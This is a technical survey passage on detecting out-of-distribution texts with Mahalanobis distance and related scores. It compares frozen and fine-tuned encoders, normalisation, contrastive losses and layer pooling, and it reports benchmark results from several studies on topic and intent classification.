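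Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that variation in embedding length can ruin the detector. If a class's embeddings followed a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length, close to $\sqrt{\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$. In several image classifiers, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Short embeddings then got small distances whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-colour images, which should be easy to reject, often produced short embeddings, so the detector accepted them as ID.

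The remedy is to divide every embedding by its length, $h/\lVert h\rVert$, before computing the means and covariance, and to do the same for each new input. Over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved all but three models. Two of those three already had embedding lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts. Normalisation helped relative distance less, lowering its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%.

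Normalisation discards the embedding's length, so the detector can no longer distinguish embeddings that differ only in length. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 0) and (6, 0) both become (1, 0). Normalising is worthwhile if length varies for reasons unrelated to familiarity, but not if OOD texts stand out by having unusually long or short embeddings.

Müller and Hein tested only image classifiers, and text encoders may need the length correction less. Podolskiy and colleagues found that the class means of a RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150 had an average length of 19.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.23, so the uneven class lengths that caused problems in the image models were almost absent. They did not report how the lengths of individual embeddings vary, and the result may not hold for frozen encoders. A reader can quickly check both on ID data by plotting embedding lengths by class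 and testing whether the Mahalanobis score of held-out ID texts rises with embedding length.

Janiak and colleagues divide each embedding $h$ by a power of its length, giving $h/\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves embeddings unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives them all length one. The best value of $\beta$ varied widely between models and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They use two properties of the ID embeddings to choose $\beta$ without OOD data.

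The first is the slope of the spectrum, found by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the within-class eigenvalues in descending order. A steep slope means that a few directions contain most of the variance, so the inverse covariance greatly magnifies the rest. The second is the local dimension, which measures how many directions the embeddings vary in around a given point. With $r_j$ for the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, and $k=50$, the estimate is

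$$m=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

In a space with many local dimensions, most of the 50 neighbours are at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms are close to zero and $m$ is large. Across image models, ordinary, marginal and relative distance all tended to detect better when the product of the local dimension and the steepness of the slope was lower.

This correlation is across models, so it does not directly give a rule for tuning any one of them. To choose $\beta$ for a single model, Janiak and colleagues use the most pronounced turning point of the product as $\beta$ varies. This is often a maximum, even though low values were better across models, and they acknowledge that the two patterns need not agree. The benefit was modest. Over 12 image models, average FPR95 was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen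 $\beta$. Like Müller and Hein's study, this one covers only vision models. For text, trying only $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ would capture most of the gain seen in the image models, with far less effort than tuning $\beta$.

### Distances to the other classes

The ordinary Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the variance of the distances to all the classes. An in-distribution embedding is usually close to one class and far from the rest, which gives a high variance, while an out-of-distribution embedding is often at similar distances from many classes. The method normalises the embeddings and subtracts a multiple of this variance from the smallest distance.

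The added term turns out to be a statistic of the logits. From the expansion at the start of this section, $D_c(h)=h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-2z_c$ when the priors are equal, apart from a constant. The quadratic term is the same for every class and drops out of the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_c[D_c(h)]=4\operatorname{Var}_c[z_c]$$

*MahaVar* therefore also combines a distance with a score that ignores the null space. In the two-dimensional example without normalisation, the variance is 64 at both (2, 0) and (2, 1). It is 0 at the midpoint, the embedding that the ordinary distance misses.

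On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the variance alone had an AUROC of 60%, but adding it raised the AUROC of the normalised distance from 87.8% to 88.6%. The gain was 1.2 points for the two networks with more embedding dimensions than classes, and 0.3 for the one with fewer. Text classifiers usually have more dimensions than classes. RoBERTa-base, for example, has five for every CLINC150 intent. But these tests, too, used only images. Kim and Yoon also tuned the weight of the variance on validation sets that included OOD images, so a team with only ID texts would have to choose the weight another way.

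## Choosing a frozen or fine-tuned encoder: evidence from topic classification

A classifier usually needs a fine-tuned encoder to be accurate, but Mahalanobis distance also works on embeddings from a frozen encoder, so a team can choose the detector's encoder separately. In tests on topic and sentiment datasets, frozen encoders were usually much better at detecting texts from other domains, while fine-tuned encoders were better at detecting texts with new labels within the same domain.

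### One cluster or many

Uppaal and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes the angles between RoBERTa-base embeddings. In the frozen encoder, the class means of 20 Newsgroups were on average 1.5° apart, while a typical post was 4.3° from the mean of its own class, so the 20 topics overlapped in a single cluster. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class means were 91° apart and a typical post was 20° from its own class mean.

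The effect of fine-tuning on detection depends on where the encoder places OOD texts. A frozen encoder tends to place texts from another domain in their own cluster, away from the ID cluster. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to separate inputs by class, so a text from another domain ends up between the classes it most resembles.

By contrast, texts from the same domain with a new label lie inside the ID cluster in the frozen encoder. On NewsCategory, the angle to the nearest class mean was on average only 0.14° larger for held-out categories than for known ones. One epoch of fine-tuning raised the difference to 12° because it opened gaps between the classes.

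These averages are only a rough guide to detection because they don't show how many OOD texts lie close to a known class. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data and RTE (sentence pairs for testing logical inference) as OOD data, the same difference grew from 27° to 30° between the first and tenth epochs, but Mahalanobis distance became less effective at separating the two datasets.

### Results on nine pairs of datasets

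Uppaal and colleagues compared the frozen encoder with three ways of fine-tuning it for ten epochs:

- **Cross-entropy** is the usual classification loss.
- **Task-adaptive pretraining** first trains the encoder for three epochs to predict masked words in the ID texts, then applies cross-entropy.
- **Supervised contrastive learning** adds a term to cross-entropy that makes embeddings of the same class more similar to each other than to those of other classes.

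They also tested the nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance from a text's embedding to its $k$-th closest training embedding. With $z$ for the text's embedding and $z_{(k)}$ for that neighbour, both scaled to length one, it is

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

This score requires no assumptions about the shape of the classes, but the detector must store every training embedding. For 20 Newsgroups, it stores 11,314 vectors, compared with 788 for Mahalanobis distance. Detection was best at $k = 1$. With fine-tuned encoders, it stayed strong until $k$ approached the number of training posts per class, roughly 400 to 600. Above that number, even an ID post's $k$-th nearest neighbour belongs to another class.

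The table gives FPR95 in percent for Mahalanobis distance.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 (film-review snippets) | 0.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 15.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.0 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (full film reviews) | 1.2 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
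| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K (image captions) | 0.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory | 0.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150, out-of-scope | 0.0 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| NewsCategory, known categories | NewsCategory, held-out categories | 93.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 46.7 |

The frozen encoder outperformed the fine-tuned encoders in all eight comparisons between different corpora, usually with no visible errors. The choice of fine-tuning objective made little difference by comparison. Most of these figures come from single runs, but three-run averages on two of the corpus pairs were the same.

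The near-perfect scores on 20 Newsgroups partly reflect an easy test, because several of the OOD datasets contain much shorter texts. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives average lengths of 289 tokens for newsgroup posts, 48 for RTE and 13 for Multi30K. IMDB film reviews average 230 tokens, much closer to the posts, and were the only OOD texts for which the frozen encoder's FPR95 rose above zero. Text length alone would probably separate several of these pairs well, so it is a useful baseline for any detector of far-OOD texts.

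On the held-out news categories, the frozen encoder's Mahalanobis AUROC was 55.0%, barely better than chance. The nearest-neighbour score reached 81.6% on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contained useful information that Mahalanobis distance did not capture. One possible cause is noise in the low-variance directions, which *ReMaD* discards for that reason. Relative Mahalanobis distance might help here too, as it greatly improved detection with a frozen BERT on CLINC150, but Uppaal and colleagues did not test it.

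After supervised contrastive fine-tuning, AUROC on the held-out categories was 87.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 92.5% for the nearest-neighbour score, but both accepted nearly half of the OOD articles at the 95% threshold. The paper's main results list these same figures for cross-entropy, apparently by mistake. Its epoch-by-epoch results give 88.7% and 92.4% for cross-entropy, and the table above uses the corresponding FPR95 values.

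### How detection changes during fine-tuning

The next table shows results during cross-entropy fine-tuning on three of the pairs. It gives accuracy on the known classes and AUROC in the other columns, all in percent. The output-based scores have no entry at epoch 0 because the frozen encoder has no trained output layer.

| Pair | Epoch | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
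|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups / RTE | 0 | – | – | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | 1 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 84.9 | 93.4 | 96.1 |
| | 4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 85.9 | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| | 10 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| IMDB / SST-2 | 0 | – | – | – | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| | 1 | 93.8 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 89.4 | 95.1 |
| | 10 | 93.9 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| NewsCategory, held-out categories | 0 | – | – | – | 81.6 | 55.0 |
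| | 1 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| | 10 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 92.4 | 88.7 |

On the two pairs of different corpora, detection with both distance scores got worse as fine-tuning continued, so Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping. On IMDB, accuracy hardly changed after the first epoch, while FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance rose from 25% to 62%. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one epoch would lower accuracy by seven points, but stopping after four would lower it by less than one point and reduce FPR95 from 28.5% to 23.8%.

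But early stopping prevents only part of the loss. On 20 Newsgroups against RTE, FPR95 rose from 0% to 22% in the first epoch and by only six more points over the next nine. On held-out news categories, stopping early hurts detection, because Mahalanobis distance kept improving for most of training. The nearest-neighbour score peaked at 93.4% on these categories after three epochs.

MSP improved with training on all three pairs, but both it and the energy score still did worse than Mahalanobis distance at the end of training. On IMDB, these two output-based scores finished with the same FPR95 (81.3%), probably because they rank inputs almost identically when there are only two classes and the classes are roughly symmetric.

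Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of training time on more models in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. They saved checkpoints of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. Longer training generally made detection worse, including for MSP. The one exception was Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, the combination for which Uppaal and colleagues found a decline.

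The results may conflict partly because the studies measured at different points in fine-tuning. With batches of 32 texts, Colombo and colleagues' first saved checkpoint came after about two epochs on 20 Newsgroups. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiment, most of the drop had already happened by then. The two studies also used different mixtures of datasets. The evidence for freezing an encoder when OOD texts come from other domains is stronger than the evidence for stopping fine-tuning at any particular point.

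*Linear probing* freezes the encoder and trains only the output layer, so the classifier and the detector can share the same embeddings. On 20 Newsgroups, however, Uppaal and colleagues got an accuracy of only about 61% after 100 epochs this way, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A better-tuned probe might do better, since the only learning rate the paper lists, $10^{-5}$, is very low for training a single new layer. Still, the class means are 1.5° apart, which makes it hard to separate the classes with a linear layer.

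### Contrastive fine-tuning

Another way to keep a single encoder is to change the training loss. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty to cross-entropy that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The idea is that tight, well-separated classes leave more empty space for OOD texts to fall into. For a batch of $M$ texts, let $P(i)$ be the other texts with the same label as text $i$, and $N(i)$ those with a different label. The penalty is

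$$L_{\text{contrast}}=\frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\max\left(0,\ \xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\right)\right].$$

The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch, so it doesn't need tuning on OOD data. For example, if class A has texts at 0 and 2 on a line and class B has texts at 3 and 4, the margin is 4. The only cross-class pair with a squared distance below 4 is the one at 2 and 3. Its squared distance is 1, so it adds a penalty of 3 before averaging. Every same-class pair adds its full squared distance, which keeps pulling texts of the same class together.

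Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, which sorts questions by the type of answer they seek. The OOD texts came from datasets for other tasks. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss cut the average FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance from 7.3% to 1.7% and hardly changed classification accuracy. The drop was largest on SST-2 (18.3% to 0.6%) and small on 20 Newsgroups (7.3% to 6.0%). The energy score's average fell only from 34.7% to 31.0%. Supervised contrastive learning raised the Mahalanobis average to 10.5%. Zhou and colleagues point out that the contrastive loss's gradient becomes very small once texts from the same class are clearly more similar than texts from different classes, so it stops pushing the classes apart.

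They fitted the means and covariance on validation texts instead of the usual training texts. This avoids distances that are too small because of fine-tuning, but it leaves few examples. TREC-10 has only 545 validation questions, too few for an invertible covariance in RoBERTa-large's 1,024 dimensions, so they had to use the pseudoinverse. The detector still worked well against other tasks' texts, but a team with more data should use it for fitting.

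New classes from the same dataset were much harder to detect. When Zhou and colleagues held out one class at a time, the margin loss raised the Mahalanobis AUROC only from 75.5% to 76.6% on TREC-10 and from 77.2% to 78.5% on 20 Newsgroups. FPR95 on TREC-10 worsened from 56% to 61%. Separating the known classes from each other apparently did little to help detect a new one.

Uppaal and colleagues retested this approach with 20 Newsgroups as ID data. With Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 averaged over the seven OOD corpora was 15.5% for the contrastive loss, 19.2% for cross-entropy and 0.2% for the frozen encoder. The contrastive results ranged from 0.5% on image captions to 38.3% on news. With the nearest-neighbour score, average FPR95 was 61% for the contrastive loss and 28% for cross-entropy, possibly because the loss acts on the unscaled embeddings, while this score first scales them to length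 one and so discards any separation in length.

### What fine-tuning removes

Chen and colleagues tested whether the trade-off holds more widely and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for up to five epochs and compared detectors on four background shifts and four semantic shifts. Fine-tuning also helped on the two semantic shifts that involve intents. The table gives FPR95 in percent for Mahalanobis distance on the other six shifts. The last column gives results for a combination of the frozen and fine-tuned encoders, explained below.

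| ID texts | OOD texts | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, margin loss | Both encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Twitter comments | Wikipedia comments | 44.4 | 88.5 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | Twitter comments | 73.7 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 85.9 |
| NewsCategory | held-out categories | 90.1 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
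| AGNews (news topics) | held-out topics | 87.6 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 63.3 |

The frozen encoder outperformed the fine-tuned one on every background shift but did worse on every new set of labels. It was still far from perfect on the two toxicity datasets. When the known texts were Wikipedia comments, it accepted almost three-quarters of the tweets as in-distribution. The near-perfect film-review results are therefore not typical of background shift. SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews average 230, which makes them unusually easy to tell apart.

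To find the cause, Chen and colleagues trained two small *probing* classifiers to predict general properties of a sentence from its embedding. One predicted the sentence's length, and the other predicted whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. If a probe becomes less accurate, the embedding has lost information about that property or stores it in a less accessible form. As fine-tuning on SST-2 progressed, both probes became less accurate and the AUROC against IMDB also fell, while sentiment accuracy tended to rise. Length does not matter for sentiment, so the training loss does not penalise the encoder for losing this information.

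This is only a correlation, so they also tested whether losing pretrained features causes the problem by trying three methods meant to preserve them. Average FPR95 on the background shifts fell from 81% to 78% with an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting, to 76% with a ten times higher learning rate for the output layer, and to 60% when they trained the output layer first and the whole network afterwards. The last method raised FPR95 on the semantic shifts from 34% to 42%. These results support the explanation, but even the best method's FPR95 on the background shifts was well above the frozen encoder's 30%.

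### Using both encoders

Since no single encoder did well on both kinds of shift, Chen and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance in each and averaged the two. The raw distances have different scales, so they first standardise each with its mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ID validation texts:

$$s_{\text{both}}(x)=\frac12\left(\frac{s_{\text{frozen}}(x)-m_{\text{frozen}}}{\sigma_{\text{frozen}}}+\frac{s_{\text{tuned}}(x)-m_{\text{tuned}}}{\sigma_{\text{tuned}}}\right)$$

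This method, called GNOME, standardises the distances from the two encoders before averaging them. Suppose validation texts have a mean distance of 800 and a standard deviation of 50 in the frozen encoder, and a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 300 in the fine-tuned one. A text from another domain has distances of 1,000 and 900. It is four standard deviations above the mean in the frozen encoder and at the mean in the fine-tuned one, so its combined score is 2. An in-distribution text with distances of 800 and 1,200 scores 0.5. Without standardisation, the two texts would average 950 and 1,000, and the in-distribution text would look more suspicious.

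Average FPR95 over all eight datasets was 36.5% for the combination, 50.3% for the frozen encoder and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. The combination did about equally well on background and semantic shifts, but on each kind one of the single encoders did better on average. The frozen encoder reached 30% on background shifts, compared with 37% for the combination, and the fine-tuned encoder reached 34% on semantic shifts, compared with 36%.

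Combining the frozen and fine-tuned encoders helped most when the OOD texts differed in both ways. With SST-2 as the known task and texts from other tasks as OOD, FPR95 was 36% for the frozen encoder, 49% for the fine-tuned one and 26% for the two combined.

The gain comes from the difference between the encoders. An ensemble of five fine-tuned models, trained from different random seeds, had an average FPR95 of 55%, barely better than a single model. Standardisation is also a compromise. Without it, FPR95 was 44% on background shifts and 33% on semantic shifts. Taking the larger of the two standardised scores, instead of their mean, was slightly worse on both kinds of shift.

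The choice of pretrained model can matter as much as the choice of score. On background shifts, frozen RoBERTa-base had an FPR95 of 30%, compared with 61% for frozen BERT-base and 59% for frozen RoBERTa-large. The larger RoBERTa was therefore much worse than the smaller one. Zhou and colleagues had found that larger models were better, but they fine-tuned theirs and used texts from other tasks as OOD data.

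### Which layer, and how to pool

All these detectors use the encoder's last layer, although earlier layers may retain information that the last one loses. Colombo and colleagues therefore averaged the embeddings of all layers. They replaced Mahalanobis distance with a *data depth*, a measure of how central a point is among the training embeddings of the predicted class. Their version projects the embeddings onto $K$ random directions:

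$$\text{depth}(h)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min(F_k,\ 1-F_k)$$

Here $F_k$ is the share of the class's training embeddings whose projection on direction $k$ is no larger than that of $h$. A point at the median in every direction has a depth of 0.5, and one outside the range of the training data in every direction has a depth of 0. A low depth suggests an OOD text. The method does not require a covariance matrix.

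They tested it on fine-tuned versions of the three encoders, with the four ID datasets that Zhou and colleagues used. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

| Embedding | Mahalanobis | Data depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| All layers, joined end to end | 90.4 | 96.1 |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2 | 97.0 |

Energy and MSP both averaged about 90%. Using all the layers helped data depth but harmed Mahalanobis distance. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged embeddings fit a Gaussian poorly. The joined embeddings probably also have too many coordinates for the training data. Joining BERT-base's 12 layers of 768 coordinates gives 9,216 coordinates, but TREC-10 has only about 4,900 training questions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse.

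Their comparison also doesn't directly test the usual Mahalanobis score. Their distance uses only the distribution of the predicted class, which implies a separate covariance for each class rather than a shared one. Data depth also gives little extra weight to low-variance directions. If a class is roughly Gaussian and its variance is spread over many directions, random projections rank points much as Euclidean distance to the class mean does. Euclidean distance on averaged layers would therefore be an informative comparison.

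The advantage of depth was large with SST-2 as in-distribution data (93.8%, against 86.3% for Mahalanobis distance on the last layer) and with IMDB (98.6% against 93.3%), but small with 20 Newsgroups. On TREC-10, last-layer Mahalanobis distance was better, at 99.0% against 97.6%.

With a frozen encoder, averaging token embeddings can improve Mahalanobis distance too. Chen and colleagues compared three embeddings from frozen RoBERTa-base. The last layer's first token gave an FPR95 of 30% on background shifts and 71% on semantic shifts. Averaging the last layer's tokens gave 36% and 56%, and averaging the tokens of the first and last layers gave 36% and 48%. Uppaal and colleagues had found no difference between the first token and the mean, but they tested 20 Newsgroups against other corpora, where both were already near-perfect. The choice of pooling hardly affected the combined score, because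 the fine-tuned encoder already detected texts with new labels.

Some methods combine tokens and layers in more elaborate ways. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) combines OOD scores from individual layers instead of averaging the embeddings first. *AP-OOD* (2026) splits the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from separate directions and replaces the mean over tokens with attention pooling, which can give some tokens more weight than others. Attention pooling could help with long texts in which only a few words are unusual, since a mean dilutes them.

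### Newer encoders

BERT and RoBERTa learned mainly to predict masked words. Many current systems use sentence encoders, which are also trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. A frozen sentence encoder might therefore separate new labels better than frozen RoBERTa.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* provides some evidence for this. Its detector uses a frozen sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters and 384-coordinate embeddings. It splits each class into two clusters, estimates a variance for every coordinate in each cluster, and divides a text's diagonal Mahalanobis distance by the cluster's radius. On CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow (programming questions in 20 classes), the paper reports F1 scores on OOD texts between 0.85% and 17.12% higher than its baselines. Tuning may explain part of the gain, since the width of the boundary differs between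 datasets. F1 also depends on the threshold as well as the embeddings.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, also removed the class labels. They fitted a single Gaussian to the averaged token embeddings, which is equivalent to using the marginal Mahalanobis distance with a small regularisation term. With frozen BERT, AUROC was 96.5% for SST-2 against other corpora but only 79.1% on CLINC150, where frozen generative models did better. Labels matter less in a frozen encoder because the class means nearly coincide, so a team with unlabelled ID texts can still fit a useful detector for texts from other domains.

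The nearest-neighbour score is a sensible check on Mahalanobis distance when the encoder is new. *TAD-Bench* (2025), which tests anomaly detectors on tasks such as spam, fake news and offensive language, found nearest-neighbour methods more robust than others across embedding models at their default settings. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) presents a method for detecting questions that a document-search system cannot answer. On some datasets, the nearest-neighbour score in all 768 dimensions was about as accurate as this method, which keeps only selected dimensions. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) provides ready-made embeddings of news, social media and scientific texts from BERT and several larger models, so readers can try several encoders with little computation.

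None of these choices guarantees a usable detector. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applied energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores to text embeddings on toxicity benchmarks. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of about 80% to 84%, but FPR95 typically exceeded 80% for all three methods. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell to 22% on one test, so unless the score's sign was reversed, the OOD texts there were usually closer to the training data than new ID texts were. Toxic and harmless comments can share topics, length and style, so a general-purpose embedding may place them close together.

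### Choosing by the expected shift

If most OOD texts will come from other domains or have a different format, the detector should use a frozen encoder, even if the classifier uses a fine-tuned one. Mahalanobis distance is a good first choice of score. The team should compare several encoders, since a larger one can be worse. They should also check that the detector beats a simple rule based on text length.

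If the main risk is new labels in a familiar domain, such as a new topic in a news feed, a fine-tuned encoder is the better choice. Both Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score are worth testing. Training should continue until validation accuracy levels off, because stopping earlier can weaken detection of new labels. A team that cannot fine-tune should avoid relying on plain Mahalanobis distance with the first-token embedding from frozen RoBERTa. Averaged token embeddings, the nearest-neighbour score and a sentence encoder are all better starting points.

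When both kinds of input are likely, or the kind is unknown, the standardised average of the two encoders' distances is the safest option tested here. It needs no OOD examples and leaves the classifier unchanged. Each text must pass through both encoders, which roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size. If there is only enough compute for one pass, fine-tuning with the margin loss is a reasonable compromise. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it cut average FPR95 on background shifts from 81% to 52% but raised it on semantic shifts from 34% to 38%.

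## How the scores perform on intent classification

Mahalanobis distance on a fine-tuned transformer had a higher AUROC than MSP in four intent-classification studies from 2021 to 2023. It also had a higher AUROC than the energy score in the three studies that tested both. Its advantage on CLINC150 is small, though, and none of the scores is reliable when unsupported requests come from the same narrow domain as the supported ones.

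### The main comparison

When Larson and colleagues released CLINC150 in 2019, every method they tried struggled with its out-of-scope queries. In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues compared older and newer text encoders on CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS. The older encoders were bag-of-words counts and two networks built on fixed word vectors, one convolutional (CNN) and one recurrent (LSTM). The newer ones were BERT, RoBERTa and their distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate the originals.

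They paired these encoders with MSP or Mahalanobis distance and also tested the likelihood ratio of Gangal and colleagues. That method compares a text's probability under a language model trained on ID requests with its probability under a second model trained on noisy copies of those requests. They used only ID data for training and tuning. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent, averaged over ten runs.

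| Encoder and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD, 12 intents | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5 / 43.9 | 94.2 / 25.8 | 92.4 / 41.6 |
| LSTM, MSP | 90.9 / 50.7 | 73.7 / 57.4 | 81.7 / 59.0 |
| CNN, MSP | 94.1 / 24.4 | 95.2 / 32.5 | 93.7 / 20.2 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 95.2 / 27.8 | 98.1 / 7.8 | 87.1 / 37.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4 / 39.9 | 97.7 / 9.3 | 83.5 / 58.1 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 / 12.5 | 99.3 / 1.8 | 95.3 / 18.2 |
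| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 / 7.3 | 99.8 / 1.0 | 97.6 / 11.2 |

With an FPR95 of 7.3%, the detector accepts 73 of CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test queries, compared with 125 for MSP. Both detectors also reject 225 of the 4,500 supported queries. ROSTD left little room for improvement because MSP already detected 98% of the OOD sentences.

The encoder mattered at least as much as the score, because Mahalanobis distance depends on the quality of the embeddings. BERT-base with Mahalanobis distance reached 97.3% and 12.5% on CLINC150, about the same as RoBERTa with plain MSP. With the CNN, switching from MSP to Mahalanobis distance improved detection a lot on ROSTD but made it clearly worse on SNIPS.

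Two 2023 papers discussed below, *FLatS* and *Pseudo Outlier Exposure*, both report somewhat weaker results for RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150, with an AUROC of about 97.6% and an FPR95 of 12% to 13%. Podolskiy and colleagues may have got better results by using a larger model, but their results table lists only "RoBERTa", without a size. A team using RoBERTa-base should probably expect to miss about one out-of-scope query in eight at the FPR95 threshold.

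### Why fine-tuning suits the distance

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the result to the geometry of the fine-tuned embeddings. On CLINC150, RoBERTa's class means are almost at right angles, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. They also have nearly equal lengths, so they lie close to a sphere centered on the origin. Individual queries have an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their class means. The CNN's class means are less distinct, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.35, and vary more in length.

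The 150 class means span at most 150 dimensions. If supported queries stay close to these means, their embeddings vary little in RoBERTa-base's remaining 618 directions. The inverse covariance then magnifies any departure in those directions. For example, where the variance is 0.01, a shift of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance. The training loss does not prevent the embeddings of unsupported queries from shifting in these directions.

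To check this, the researchers split each test query's distance into contributions from the principal components, ordered from most to least variance. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, out-of-scope queries stood out in the components beyond the 150th. The pattern was much weaker or absent in the CNN and in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

This explanation is incomplete because the components come from embeddings with their class means subtracted, so they describe how queries scatter around the means. The closeness of queries to their means does not determine the directions in which they scatter. The break near the 150th component is therefore an observation about this model and dataset, and it may fall elsewhere in others. Still, its position is consistent with the fact that the logits can depend on at most 150 directions of the vector that enters the last linear layer. If the low-variance directions overlap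 with directions that do not affect the logits, Mahalanobis distance uses information that MSP and energy lack.

Euclidean distance, which weights all directions equally, did far worse than Mahalanobis distance in these tests. Xu and colleagues had found only a small benefit from using the covariance, but their recurrent network's hidden states had 128 dimensions and therefore far fewer spare directions. The marginal and partial versions of Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as the ordinary one.

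Larger models detected out-of-scope queries better on CLINC150, with a smaller difference on ROSTD. But Chen and colleagues found that frozen RoBERTa-large did much worse than the base model on background shifts, so a larger model may not help without fine-tuning. RoBERTa also outperformed BERT, which Podolskiy and colleagues attribute to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data. Distillation made MSP perform worse but barely affected Mahalanobis distance, which is useful for assistants that run on phones and other small devices.

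They also found that Mahalanobis distance needed less training data than MSP. This is compatible with the few-shot results because a tenth of CLINC150's training set is still 1,500 queries, about twice the number of dimensions in RoBERTa-base, and the covariance estimate fails with far fewer examples. The researchers raise the more practical concern that the embedding geometry may deteriorate if the encoder also serves as the classifier and overfits.

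### What the detector gets wrong

Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 are labelling errors in the dataset, such as the weather request labelled as out-of-scope. In other cases, the detector was wrong. It accepted "how old is Jennifer Anniston?" because a supported intent covers questions about the assistant's own age, and it accepted "read my friend's text message" although the assistant can send texts but not read them.

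The last example is the most worrying for a deployed assistant. The two requests share a topic and most of their vocabulary but differ in the action requested. A classifier trained on 150 intents can recognise the texting intent from the word "text" alone, because no other supported intent requires distinguishing sending from reading. If the embedding does not represent that difference, no score computed from the embedding can detect it. Podolskiy and colleagues call such pairs the greatest challenge for the method.

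On ROSTD, similar meanings also caused errors, as did supported requests in the test set that used different words from those in training. Such differences in wording can cause false alarms, and more varied training examples are the obvious remedy.

On SNIPS, results can depend heavily on which intents are held out. RoBERTa's FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance averaged 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The difficult split has searching for film screenings as a known intent and searching for creative works as a held-out one. The other known intents, such as playing music or booking a restaurant, are so different from searching for screenings that the classifier never has to learn exactly what defines a screening search.

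Holding out two of the seven intents allows 21 different splits. Ten of these hold out one of the two search intents, ten keep both as known, and one, which Ouyang and colleagues used, holds out both. An average over ten random splits therefore depends heavily on how many hold out just one search intent. A comparison of two scores should use the same splits for both, and ideally take the difference on each split before averaging.

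### Unsupported requests from the same domain

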